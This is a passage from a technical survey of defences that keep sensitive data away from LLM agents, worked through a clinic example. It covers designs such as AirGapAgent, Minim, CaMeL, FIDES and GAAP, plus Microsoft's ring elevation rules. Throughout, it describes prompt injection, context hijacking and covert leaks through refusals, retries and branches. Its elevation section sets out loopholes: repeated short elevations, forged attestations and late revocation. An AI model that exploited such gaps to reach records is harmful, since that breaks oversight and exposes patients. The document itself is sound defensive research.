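*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that talks to outsiders on a user's behalf, for instance to book a restaurant. In an attack called context hijacking, an outsider misleads the assistant about the situation. In one example, the restaurant's message claims that aliens have invaded and will attack unless the assistant reveals the user's age.

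The defence divides the work between two language models. The first, called the minimizer, receives the user's task, the user's data and a general privacy instruction, and selects the data the task needs. The second receives only the selected data and talks to the restaurant. The minimizer never receives the restaurant's messages, so the restaurant cannot influence the selection. If the restaurant asks for other data, the user decides whether to release it.

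The researchers tested the design on 20 invented people, each with 26 items of personal data, in eight tasks. These were the results for Google's Gemini Ultra on the easier part of the test:

| Agent | Attack | Needed data shared | Private data protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the data | No | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| One model with all the data | Yes | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| AirGapAgent | No | 88.7% | 97.2% |
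| AirGapAgent | Yes | 87.3% | 96.7% |

The single model had a prompt telling it to protect the data, but one message defeated that instruction more than half the time. AirGapAgent protected the data much better but failed to supply about one in ten needed items. With the other three models tested, it protected between 86.8 and 92.0 per cent of the private data under attack. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are out of date. Gemini Ultra produced the answer key, which probably helped the agent built on it.

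In a separate experiment, the minimizer received only a broad area such as "health" instead of a specific task. Average protection fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent, even with no hijacking. For booking a flu vaccine, it fell from 99.7 to 56.7 per cent. The clinic's task system should therefore record "appeal a refused claim for the visit of 3 March" and not just "billing".

Bagdasarian and colleagues assume that the user's stored data is trustworthy, which does not hold in the clinic because a patient's file contains letters from outsiders. If the minimizer read the insurer's PDF, the planted line could mislead it before the main agent started. A safer minimizer would choose from field names and labels that the clinic wrote itself.

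### AgentSandbox: a new agent for each task

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) puts a minimizer inside a larger design called AgentSandbox. A permanent agent holds the user's profile and never communicates with outside parties. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, gives it the data the minimizer selects, and deletes it when the task ends. Fixed rules check the temporary agent's traffic with outside services, and another filter checks its answer before it reaches the permanent agent. An instruction planted in the insurer's letter would reach only the temporary agent and would normally be deleted with it.

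They tested AgentSandbox with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions that Ji and colleagues also used. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 26.67 and 74.29 per cent of the time, depending on the group of tasks. With AgentSandbox, the range was 0.83 to 7.14 per cent. When there was no attack, the agent completed an average of 82.00 per cent of tasks with AgentSandbox and 83.81 per cent without it.

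These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the minimizer contributed. They also measure whether an attacker got the agent to do something, not how much unnecessary data the agent received. A simple defence in the same test is more informative about filtering. It had a model choose the tools each task needed and removed the rest before the agent started. Attacks then succeeded between 2.92 and 15.28 per cent of the time, but average task completion without an attack fell to 71.24 per cent because the defence sometimes removed a tool the agent later needed.

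### Minim: scoring what is on the screen

Filtering is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. When asked to reply to an email, it may also see a login code in a notification and the contents of other windows. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a small model on the user's device to filter the screen before anything goes to the agent's model on a remote server.

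The small model gives each element of the screen two scores from 0 to 10. The sensitivity score *s* does not depend on the task, while the necessity score *n* does. A fixed rule then decides what happens to the element:

- If *n* is below 1, the filter removes the element.
- If *n* is at least 1 and *s* is at least 5, the filter replaces the sensitive value with a placeholder.
- If *n* is at least 1 and *s* is below 5, the filter keeps the element unchanged.

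A login code is highly sensitive and isn't needed to reply to an email, so the filter should remove it. During a login, the code's necessity score rises, and the agent sees that a code exists but not its digits.

Training concentrates on the costliest mistake, which is to treat a sensitive and irrelevant element as necessary. Yu and colleagues multiply each error in the necessity score by

1 + λ(*s*/10)(1 − *n*/10)

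where *s* and *n* are the correct scores and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If λ is 1, an error on an irrelevant element with a sensitivity of 10 counts double, while an error on a fully necessary element counts once.

On 662 test cases, Minim kept about 12 per cent of the elements on a page but 94.9 per cent of those critical to the task. It leaked 10.1 per cent of the irrelevant sensitive material that sending the whole page would have leaked. Seven general language models, prompted to give the same two scores, kept 95.1 to 96.6 per cent of the critical elements but leaked 19.4 to 31.2 per cent of that material. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, leaked the most.

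When Yu and colleagues removed those elements instead of replacing them with placeholders, the share of critical buttons and input fields that survived fell from 99.3 to 96.5 per cent, and leakage barely changed. But the test measured only how many elements survived, not whether an agent could finish its task with them. The study also excludes prompt injection and the information that builds up over many steps, both of which matter to the clinic.

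### The weakness of letting a model choose

All three systems rely on a model to judge what information is needed, but the evidence is against letting a model judge permission as well. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses language models to enforce role-based access, reports 85 per cent accuracy on synthetic data, or about one wrong decision in seven.

Thornton and colleagues tested a more cautious arrangement, in which a model labels the documents once and ordinary code enforces the labels. They used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two settings. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78 to 86 per cent of documents, but the exact list of permitted roles for only 23 to 80 per cent. As a result, the gate allowed 9 to 64 reads that the written policy forbade. The labels from GPT-5.4 led to the fewest forbidden reads, but also made the gate refuse 100 of the 259 reads that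 the policy allowed.

The labels were also unstable. When each model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed from one run to another. A majority vote did not reliably help. For Sonnet 5, it produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any single run. In a separate test on 214 cases based on court decisions under HIPAA, the most accurate model matched the court-based answer 87.8 per cent of the time but allowed 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures.

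The clinic in this study was invented and one person wrote the correct labels, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. That doesn't explain the instability, which the researchers measured without using those labels. They attribute it to the fact that a document's content shows how sensitive it is but not who should receive it. For example, a reader can't tell from a note about depression which of the clinic's nurses may read it.

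Need is a more suitable question for a model, because the answer depends largely on the task and the content. Even so, Minim's comparison shows general models keeping too much. The clinic can limit the harm by letting the model choose only among items that the gate has already permitted:

context = permitted items ∩ needed items

A mistaken or misled minimizer can then omit something useful or include a bill the task doesn't need, but it cannot release the clinical note to the receptionist's agent. The minimizer's choice among permitted items still matters, because an unnecessary bill can end up in a letter to the wrong person.

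### Leaks from listings and refusals

The list of what an agent can request may itself disclose a secret, for example through the entry "referral to oncology, 3 March". A ring 3 agent learns little about any one patient from seeing a skill named "HIV treatment appeals" if every agent at the clinic has it. But if the harness shows that skill only when the patient's file calls for it, the name reveals the diagnosis.

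A refusal can be just as revealing. "You are not cleared to read this patient's psychiatric file" confirms that the file exists, especially if the reply for other patients is "no such file". Even if the wording is identical, a longer delay for forbidden files could reveal that they exist.

To keep listings from revealing sensitive information, the system can give each title and description its own label and pass it through the gate like any other item. A title such as "Psychiatric discharge summary" is then Restricted, and the receptionist's agent sees either no entry or a neutral one such as "Letter, 3 March". Neutral titles make it harder for the agent to find what it needs, and staff have to maintain two titles for each sensitive document.

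The gate should give the same reply whether a record is absent or forbidden, such as "No record is available for this request. Contact the practice manager if you expected one." The receptionist then can't tell a misspelt name from a restricted file, and may waste time on the wrong problem. The agent may also report that no record exists when it just hasn't received one. That could be dangerous if a nurse asked about allergies and took "no record available" to mean "no allergies". The clinic could reduce this risk by letting all clinical staff see that an allergy record exists, even when its details are restricted.

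Thornton and colleagues' gate can either withhold a document silently or give the model a reason. A clinic can choose between the two case by case if it gives the reason its own access label, as it does the document. A doctor cleared to know that a psychiatric file exists can then learn why the gate withheld it, while a receptionist gets the standard reply. Standard replies still do not stop someone from inferring withheld information by combining the answers to many permitted questions.

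### What staging costs in accuracy

An agent that sees only part of the material might do worse work. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) measured this by having agents answer questions about whole books. Some agents received the plain text and could search it freely. Others received a skill with one level of staging, in which a description of the book leads to an index of its sections. In a third setup, each section was a separate skill, and the descriptions of all the skills stayed in the context.

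With a single book, one level of staging made little difference to Codex, which already searched the text well. It helped more when the agent searched poorly. With 20 books, Codex scored 0.26 on open questions in English with the plain text and 0.46 with one level of staging. Turning every section into a skill lowered the score to 0.27. On one set of multiple-choice questions about single books, this deeper staging cut another agent's score from 0.91 to 0.64.

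Staging did not always help. With five books, Codex answered multiple-choice questions better from the plain text, and with 20 books in Chinese, Claude Code also scored higher without staging. The models had probably memorised some of the English novels during training, which makes the multiple-choice results harder to interpret.

He and colleagues tested accuracy and cost, using books that contained no forbidden material. Their results suggest that the clinic can stage an agent's access without making its work much worse, if it uses a single well-described index. That layout is also easier to protect than the deeper arrangement, which shows all the section descriptions from the start. With a single index, the descriptions stay out of the context until the agent opens it, so the gate can check them then. They did not test how well an agent copes when the gate replaces the descriptions with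 neutral titles.

### Governing which skills an agent loads

Skills bring in tools as well as text, so loading one can give the agent a new way to send information out. Google Cloud offers a check on skill loading, called a semantic governance policy, for agents built with its Agent Development Kit. These agents use four tool calls to list skills, load them, fetch their resources and run their scripts. The policy intercepts each call and compares it with rules that an administrator has written in ordinary language.

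Google's example rule blocks an agent from loading any skill that can send messages or write to external systems if the chat history contains material from inbound email, web pages or uploaded documents. If an agent reads a web page and then tries to load the skill for sending email, the rule blocks the load, so the email tool never becomes available in that session.

Under this rule, once the clinic's agent reads the insurer's PDF, it can no longer load the email skill to send the appeal, even though sending the appeal is the purpose of the task. The agent could draft the letter for the receptionist to send, or a second agent that has not read the PDF could send it after a person checks it.

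If the agent loaded the email skill before it opened the PDF, a rule that covers only loading won't stop it from using the skill, so the clinic also needs a rule for running the skill's scripts. Rules written in ordinary language can also be ambiguous, because an administrator may not have considered, for example, whether a calendar invitation counts as a message. If the clinic already knows which skills can send information out, it can label them and have ordinary code apply the rule, which gives the same result every time.

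## Letting an agent use data it cannot read

A claim may be refused because of a diagnosis the receptionist isn't cleared to see. Moving the agent to a higher ring does not help in that case, but the agent can often finish the job without reading the diagnosis. Software outside the model can insert the hidden value where a tool needs it, give the agent a less revealing version, or answer a limited question about it.

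### References

To appeal the refusal, the agent has to fill in the insurer's web form, which requires the patient's policy number. The model doesn't need to read the number to get it into the right field. The gate can keep the number and give the agent a reference to it, such as `policy-number:7f3a`. The agent passes the reference to the form tool, and trusted code checks the destination and fills in the real number.

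In *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built references into an experimental version of Android. Before text from app pages, files, notifications or outside services' replies reaches the agent, the system moves sensitive values into a vault and leaves placeholders that show only the type of value, such as a payment card or a home address. The replies matter because the insurer's confirmation page may repeat the policy number the agent has just submitted.

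The agent can ask a trusted component, the vault executor, to format, compare, check or combine hidden values. If the result is still sensitive, the executor returns another placeholder. When the agent tries to send a value, the executor checks the source, purpose and destination against a policy and asks the user for approval if necessary. It then fills in the field or inserts the value into the outgoing request.

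The evidence for this protection is limited. Zhao and colleagues tested it on one payment app, which they had built for the test with its sensitive fields already marked. The protection passed all five checks. For example, the agent saw card and account details only as placeholders. In an ordinary app without such marks, AOHP has to detect sensitive values using rules, and the checks didn't measure how many it would miss. The agent also completed 75.56 per cent of a set of 30 phone tasks on AOHP, compared with 54.44 per cent on standard Android, but that gain reflects the whole system, which also gives agents better ways to operate apps.

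Placeholders need neutral names for the same reason that document titles do: `medication:7f3a`, not `hiv-medication:7f3a`.

### GAAP and its guarantee

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, use references in a system called GAAP, which works as follows:

1. The user stores private values under names such as "date of birth". The model receives the names but not the values.
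2. The model writes a program for the task, which fetches each value by name.
3. GAAP analyses the program to find out which values could reach which outside services.
4. Before each call to a service, GAAP looks up whether the user allows that recipient to have that item. If the user has never decided, GAAP asks and can store the answer.
5. GAAP makes the call and records the disclosure.

The guarantee holds against an adversary who sees everything the model receives, controls everything it outputs and runs some of the outside services. This adversary learns no private data except what the user has authorised for the model's provider or for those services. A successful prompt injection doesn't break the guarantee, because the model doesn't hold the data or control who receives it.

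The guarantee holds only if users keep private details out of their requests. A receptionist who types "appeal the claim for her depression treatment" has already disclosed the diagnosis. The guarantee also depends on accurate human-written notes about who receives the data sent to each tool and what the tool might later return. If a note wrongly lists an insurer's website as never repeating a policy number, GAAP will not check the site's replies for the number. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a planted instruction could still make the agent cancel an appointment, as long as no private data went to an unauthorised recipient.

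Stanley and colleagues built a set of 20 tasks and tried three planted instructions, each meant to extract a social security number or a phone number. None succeeded against GAAP. An undefended agent added the social security number to its tool calls in 75 per cent of tasks. When a second language model judged each call, that figure fell to 15 per cent. But in the only two tasks where the agent could put the social security number in place of a phone number, the judge approved every call that did so. GAAP blocked those calls because it tracks where a value came from, regardless of what the value looks like.

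GAAP interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks, or about twice per task, and it should prompt less often as it stores more answers. In a clinic, the receptionist shouldn't be the one answering these prompts, because the gate is meant to limit what the receptionist can release. The practice manager and the senior doctor would have to set the permissions in advance.

### Projections

A reference shows the agent only the type of the data, which is sometimes not enough. To tell whether a letter is going outside the clinic, for example, the agent needs the domain of the email address but not the name before the @ sign. A projection gives the agent only the part it needs.

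*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) sets out rules for choosing projections, based on a system running in a few private pilots. The system limits what data goes to the software that approves an agent's actions and to the permanent log of those actions, but it doesn't limit what the agent reads. To keep data from the agent, a clinic would have to apply the projections before the data enters the agent's context, a use Oswal did not test.

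Oswal sorts every field of every action into one of three tiers:

- **Policy:** a rule may need the value, and the value doesn't identify a person or record. It passes unchanged.
- **Derived:** a rule needs to know something about the value, but the value itself is identifying. Only a projection passes.
- **Payload:** no rule has a legitimate use for the value. Nothing passes.

In Oswal's worked example, an agent emails Jane.Doe@Customer.COM with the subject "patient 778812 discharge summary" and two attachments. The approval software receives only the domain customer.com, the message size and the number of attachments, so it can apply a rule about outside recipients without access to Jane Doe's name or the patient's number. If Oswal had classified whole actions instead of fields, the clinic would have had to choose between disclosing the subject line and giving up rules about recipients.

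Five projections cover the derived fields in Oswal's set of actions:

| Projection | What passes | What it can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `recipient_domain` | The part of an email address after the @ sign | The recipient's organisation and, over time, the pattern of correspondence |
| `payee_known` | Whether a payee is on an approved list | One yes-or-no fact |
| `endpoint_host` | The name of an outside web service | The type of illness, if the service is a specialist medical one |
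| `endpoint_path_template` | The path of a web address, with identifiers replaced and the query removed | The purpose of the request, or a username that looks like an ordinary word |
| `resource_path_prefix` | The folder that holds a file, without the file's name | The kind of record |

The software refuses by default, so it withholds any field that nobody has classified, and a rule about that field fails to match. If a field requires a projection that the software doesn't have, the software withholds the field rather than substituting a similar projection.

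Oswal also reports that the first version of `resource_path_prefix` failed to remove an identifier. It replaced any part of a file path that was all digits or in a standard identifier format, and kept the file name. It left the sample record `patient-record-778812` unchanged because the digits were attached to words. A test caught the mistake by searching the whole output for the number, not just the field where it belonged. Oswal's correction removes the last part of the path entirely, so the projection no longer has to recognise every form an identifier might take, although rules can no longer distinguish file types. The same reasoning favours splitting the clinic's appointments into separate fields over trying to strip sensitive words from free text.

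Tier assignments also need protection, because if an administrator moved the subject line from payload to policy, every later subject line would pass without warning. Oswal's remedy is an optional agent-side limit, off by default, that can withhold more than the central settings require but never less.

The log in this design contains a hash, a fixed-length value computed from the complete original request. An auditor who has a copy of the request can check that it matches the hash. But anyone who can read the log can test guesses the same way. If the only unknown in a request is a six-digit patient number, a computer can try all million possibilities in seconds.

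### An isolated model that reads the text

Projections suit fields with a known format. A clinical note is free text, so something has to read it to extract a fact.

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides this work between two language models. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the privileged model receives the user's request and decides which actions to take, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no access to privileged tools. An instruction planted in the insurer's PDF could corrupt the quarantined model's summary, but it could not make that model send an email.

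CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a detailed version of the pattern. The privileged model writes a Python program for the whole task, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when text needs reading. It stores the results in variables, which act as references because the privileged model can name them in its program without seeing their contents. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the arguments came from and whether a policy allows that tool to receive them.

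CaMeL's main purpose is to prevent planted text from steering the agent. The same separation can hide a clinical note from the main agent, but the quarantined model still reads it, so the company running that model receives the note. GAAP offers a similar isolated model and treats each use of it as a disclosure that needs permission. A clinic could avoid disclosing the note to an outside company by running the quarantined model on its own computers.

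A CaMeL program is fixed before any data arrives. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible system, FIDES, in which the main model can look at a short answer and then choose its next step. It specifies the form of the answer when it asks the question, and the software forces the quarantined model's reply into that form. Costa and colleagues rank the forms by how much information they can carry:

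yes or no ⊑ one item from a fixed list ⊑ free text

Here ⊑ means "carries no more than". A choice from a list of *n* items can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, but free text could contain the whole note. A policy can therefore let the agent see a yes-or-no answer but not a paragraph. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses a version of FIDES that lets only yes-or-no answers and choices from a limited list reach the planning model during the task.

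The quarantined model also needs a way to report that it can't answer. In *SPA* (2026), it receives only the question and the relevant data, with no tools and no record of the wider plan, and it reports failure if the output format includes a value for it. Adding "cannot tell" to yes and no raises the maximum leakage per answer from 1 bit to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits. The extra leakage is usually worth accepting, because a model without that option has to guess when the data doesn't contain the answer.

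Restricting the form of an answer limits how much it can reveal, but the answer can still be false. Text planted in a patient's file could change an answer from "no" to "yes", so the clinic shouldn't let an isolated model's answer alone trigger a payment or a change to a medical record.

### The refused claim, answered in one bit

Suppose the insurer's letter says only that the claim "does not meet the policy's conditions". The bill, which the receptionist may read, shows the treatment code. The diagnosis code is in the clinical record. Since both are codes, ordinary software can compare them without a second model:

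1. The agent reads the treatment code and receives a reference to the diagnosis code.
2. It asks the gate, "Does the treatment code match the diagnosis code?"
3. Trusted code retrieves the diagnosis and looks up the pair in the insurer's list of treatments covered for each diagnosis.
4. The gate returns "no" and nothing else.
5. The agent tells the receptionist that the insurer doesn't cover this treatment for the recorded diagnosis, and suggests that a clinician check the code.

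The receptionist now has an explanation and a next step, and the diagnosis never entered the agent's context. But the answer comes from Restricted data, so releasing it is a declassification, and the senior doctor should approve the exact question in advance. If the agent could write its own questions, a misled agent or a curious user could ask whether the patient has HIV.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average. If *p* is the probability of a "yes", the average is

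*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two answers are equally likely. That average can hide a serious disclosure, because the receptionist already knows the treatment, and a treatment may have only a few uses. The table gives two invented cases in which every possible diagnosis is equally likely:

| Diagnoses the treatment is used for | Diagnoses the insurer covers it for | Possible diagnoses after "yes" | Possible diagnoses after "no" | Average information revealed |
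|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 0.81 bits |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.72 bits |

The question about the treatment with five uses reveals less on average, but a "no" identifies the diagnosis exactly. The clinic should consider how many possible diagnoses each answer would leave, as well as the number of bits it reveals. It could allow the question only if both answers would leave at least 20 diagnoses, and send other cases to a clinician. The gate must apply this test before reading the patient's record. If it refused only when the true answer was revealing, the refusal would reveal that answer. The test also covers only one question, and several individually harmless answers can together identify a diagnosis.

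### Limiting where a released value can go

An agent that has the "no" could put it in a note to the receptionist or, by mistake, in a letter to the patient's employer. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a typed release, which ties a value to one use. For example, a model might propose a file path it found in an error log. Trusted code puts the path into a standard form, checks it against the current state of the system and issues a release for one field, such as the path of the file to edit. The release doesn't allow the path to fill any other field or choose which tool to run. Text without a release can still be quoted in a comment, where it can't authorise anything.

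Santos-Grueiro designed typed releases to protect actions from untrusted text, which the agent can read freely. In 400 test runs on programming tasks, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorised action got past the check. The tests didn't measure leaks. The clinic could adapt the idea by releasing the "no" only for the explanation field of an internal message. That would work only if trusted code filled in the field from a reference, because an agent that has read the "no" can repeat it in other words.

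Hidden values can also escape when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several CaMeL agents and found that one could insert hidden text into the instructions it wrote for the next, whose privileged model then read that text as part of a trusted request. In their test, this let planted text take control of the second agent. In the clinic, the same step would show the diagnosis to an agent that should only have had a reference. Their solution sends instructions and hidden values separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a benchmark with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent alone, and never with the separate channels.

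Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two leaks in CaMeL's interpreter that Garby and colleagues identified in 2026. The first involves branches in a program. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to false and changes it to true only if the diagnosis is cancer. For a patient without cancer, the program skips the change, and the interpreter may treat "urgent" as harmless even though its value reveals that the patient doesn't have cancer. The second leak comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL sends the error back to the model so that it can write a new program, and an error that occurs only for certain diagnoses reveals something about the patient to the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted form of Python with a language designed for security, because Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove what a program can disclose.

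### The cost in completed tasks

Agents complete fewer tasks when they can't see the data. The results below are for AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks used in several earlier tests, with no attacks. The GPT-4o figures are unweighted averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Design | Model | Tasks completed by an ordinary agent | Tasks completed with the design | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
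| References only | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 46.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES: references and an isolated model | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 60.6% | Costa and colleagues |
| GAAP | GPT-5 | 80.1% | 64.6% | Stanley and colleagues |
| CaMeL, one attempt | GPT-5 | 80.1% | 64.6% | Stanley and colleagues |
| CaMeL, up to ten attempts | GPT-5 | 80.1% | 71.0% | Stanley and colleagues |

The FIDES figure understates how much keeping data hidden hinders the agent, because in that test the agent could resort to reading the hidden text. CaMeL's best result depends on the retries that can leak information. Retries can also repeat an action, such as sending a letter twice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which seems too favorable given a loss of 9 to 15 percentage points.

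The loss is smaller with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. To get reasonable results, they had to add a full description of each tool's output, because the privileged model writes code for data it hasn't seen. A clinic would need to describe its billing and records tools in the same detail.

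Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Sometimes a result required an extra step that the program didn't include. In other cases a tool couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, and the program carried on. At the clinic, an agent might request the bill for 3 March, receive the one for 13 March and write the appeal about the wrong visit. Trusted code can catch this error by checking the date and patient on every record it returns.

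### Tasks that need the text itself

How much a clinic loses depends on its work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent's next step depends on what it finds. That was true of 5 per cent of the office tasks but 43.8 per cent of the banking tasks. A limited answer is enough for some of these dependent tasks. For example, the agent can learn from a yes-or-no answer that an email contains a meeting request, then pass the date and guests to the calendar by reference.

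Other tasks require judgement about the sensitive text as a whole. A doctor may ask an agent which parts of a clinical note best support an appeal, whether two notes contradict each other, or whether the insurer has misread the history. Nobody can list the possible answers in advance, and a useful answer discloses much of what the note contains. An isolated model could write the clinical paragraph, and the main agent could insert it in the appeal letter by reference. But because the main agent couldn't read the paragraph, a person cleared to read the note would have to check it against the rest of the letter and make any improvements.

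Existing systems handle such tasks by letting the main model read the text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reproduces instructions for FIDES that tell the model to bring hidden text into its own context when the isolated model's answers aren't enough. GAAP first asks the user for permission to send the text to the model's provider. In the clinic, neither the agent nor the receptionist should make that choice, because letting the agent read the clinical note requires the same authority as any other request to read it.

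## Raising an agent to a higher ring

When a doctor asks the agent which passages of a clinical note best support an appeal, the agent has to read the note. The doctor's clearance covers it, but the agent started the task in ring 3, so the gate must first raise it to ring 1. This temporary move is an elevation, and in the clinic it has five steps:

1. The agent asks for the note of 3 March, gives a reason, and states how long it needs access.
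2. The gate checks the request against the doctor's clearance, the recorded task and the clinic's rules, and consults a person if the rules require it.
3. The gate grants access to that note, for that task.
4. The access ends when the time runs out or the task finishes, whichever comes first.
5. The gate records the request, the decision, who made it and what the agent read.

When the access ends, the note is still in the context, so the agent also needs limits on what it can send afterwards.

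### Microsoft's elevation rules

The Microsoft specification that defines the four rings also sets rules for elevation. A request includes the agent's identity, the session, the current and target rings, the duration, a reason and the agent's trust score. Ring 2 requires a score of at least 0.50, and ring 1 requires at least 0.85 and an attestation, a statement from a sponsor who supports the request. The software must refuse any request for ring 0. An elevation lasts 300 seconds by default, and the software shortens requests for more than an hour to one hour. An agent can hold only one elevation at a time in a session, and a child agent can't be in a more privileged ring than its parent.

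The scores needed for an elevation are lower than those needed to hold the same ring permanently, which leads to results like these:

| Trust score | Ring without elevation | Ring requested | Sponsor's attestation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 | 2 | Not needed | Elevation to ring 2 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Refusal: the score is below 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 | No | Refusal: no sponsor |
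| 0.90 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Elevation to ring 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 or 2 | 0 | Yes | Refusal: ring 0 is never available |

An agent with a score of 0.55 normally runs in ring 3, because ring 2 requires a score above 0.60, but it can enter ring 2 for a few minutes. An agent with a score of 0.80 can't enter ring 1, even with a sponsor.

The time limit applies to each elevation, not to the total time an agent spends elevated. None of the listed grounds for refusal covers repeated requests, so the agent with 0.55 could ask again whenever its elevation expired and spend most of the day in ring 2. A single 300-second elevation is also long enough for an agent to fetch about 15,000 records at ring 1's default limit of 50 requests a second. The clinic should therefore restrict each elevation to named records and count repeated requests for elevation.

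The request must include a reason, but it can't be refused because of what the reason is. The rules also treat the attestation as plain text and only require it to be present. A misled agent could supply a false attestation or a false score, so the clinic's gate should look up the score itself and confirm that the attestation came from the doctor's login.

Microsoft's software revokes expired elevations in a periodic sweep, so an elevation could stay active past its expiry time if a sweep runs late. The gate can avoid this by checking the expiry time at every read. It should also end a child agent's access when the parent's elevation ends. The specification sets the child's limit when the parent delegates, so a child created during an elevation might otherwise keep the higher ring.

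Each entry in Microsoft's log contains a hash of the previous entry, so anyone who checks the chain can detect a later change. An entry identifies the agent, session, action and time, and the software keeps it for 180 days by default. To tell a patient a year later why an agent opened her note, the clinic would need to keep entries longer and also record the reason and the approver.

### What a trust score can't establish

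A high trust score doesn't show that an agent needs a particular record. An agent with a score of 0.97 may have booked 10,000 appointments without a mistake, but it doesn't need a patient's psychiatric history to book another.

The score is also unreliable during an attack. Suppose the agent opens the insurer's letter and the planted line leads it to request the patient's full record. Its score is still 0.97, because nobody has detected anything wrong. Microsoft's specification recommends demoting an agent when its score falls too low, but by then the agent may have read the record. The specification also provides for quarantining a misbehaving agent, but notes that the reference software doesn't yet enforce this.

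Microsoft's score also includes "environmental factors", so an operator could lower it whenever an agent opens an outside document. But that would be a rule about what is in the context, and the gate can apply such a rule without a score.

Other designs don't rely on general trust in the agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for authorizing each action separately. In *The Agent Access Model* (Cloudflare, August 2026), Silverlock proposes checking each action against the agent's identity, its task and what it has already accessed. A high score should never be enough to justify an elevation, but a score can still be a reason to refuse one. If an agent has recently sent letters to the wrong insurer, the clinic shouldn't raise it to a higher ring, even for a legitimate task.

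### Untrusted text may not cause an elevation

The missing condition concerns where the request came from. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the record of who gave authority to whom from the record of where each piece of content came from. A check should use both. In the clinic, the first record shows that the doctor may read the note and may have an agent read it for her. The second shows whether the text that prompted the request came from a source entitled to prompt it. An insurer may write to the clinic, but its letter cannot authorize anyone to open medical records. The gate therefore needs a rule that text from an untrusted source may not cause an elevation.

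The gate can't tell which sentence caused a model to make a request, but it can keep track of what was in the context. FIDES, the system that keeps untrusted text in variables, treats anything a model produces from a mixture of trusted and untrusted text as untrusted. If the clinic applies the same principle to elevation, the gate grants a request only when all three of these conditions hold:

- The effective clearance dominates the item's label.
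- The recorded task needs the item.
- Everything in the context came from a trusted source.

The last condition would block many ordinary appeals, because the agent usually reads the refusal letter before it discovers that it needs the note. The clinic can deal with this in several ways:

- When the doctor decides to appeal on clinical grounds, the task system can list the note as an input. Her decision then causes the elevation, before the agent opens the letter.
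- The gate can start a new agent that has never read the letter and give it only the note and the doctor's question.
- A person with the right clearance can approve the request, knowing that the context contains an outside letter.

The new agent is the safest choice when the question concerns only the note, because the agent that reads the note never receives the planted line. If the task requires both the note and the letter, the clinic has to use one of the other methods and restrict what the agent can send.

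Planted text can also influence the reason the agent gives the approver. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* warns that attackers may try to manipulate what an approval prompt shows, and recommends displaying security labels and the origin of the data. In the clinic, the prompt could read "Clinical note, 3 March. Task: appeal. The agent has read one outside letter." The gate would supply those facts from its own records and mark the agent's explanation as unverified.

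### Rule, model or person

A fixed rule, a second model or a person can make the decision, and each tends to make different mistakes:

| Decider | Typical mistake | Delay | Burden on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Refuses a legitimate request that nobody foresaw | Negligible | Writing and updating rules |
| Second model | Accepts a false but plausible reason, or answers the same request differently on another occasion | One model call | Checking samples of its decisions |
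| Person | Approves without reading | However long it takes to reach someone | One interruption per request |

In the KAIROS experiment described earlier, a model decided the cases that the policy left open. This doubled the share of harmless tasks completed compared with refusing all those cases, but a few attacks succeeded. That may be acceptable for file access on a test machine, but less so when a successful attack could release a psychiatric history.

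Some products already let a model approve actions. Claude Code, for example, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions instead of the user, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026). The paper is based on documentation rather than performance tests, so it gives no error rate for the classifier.

People can recognise unusual cases, but they become careless when they see too many prompts. Silverlock cites Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people stopped paying attention. He proposes keeping human approval for new or changed task permissions and for selected high-risk actions.

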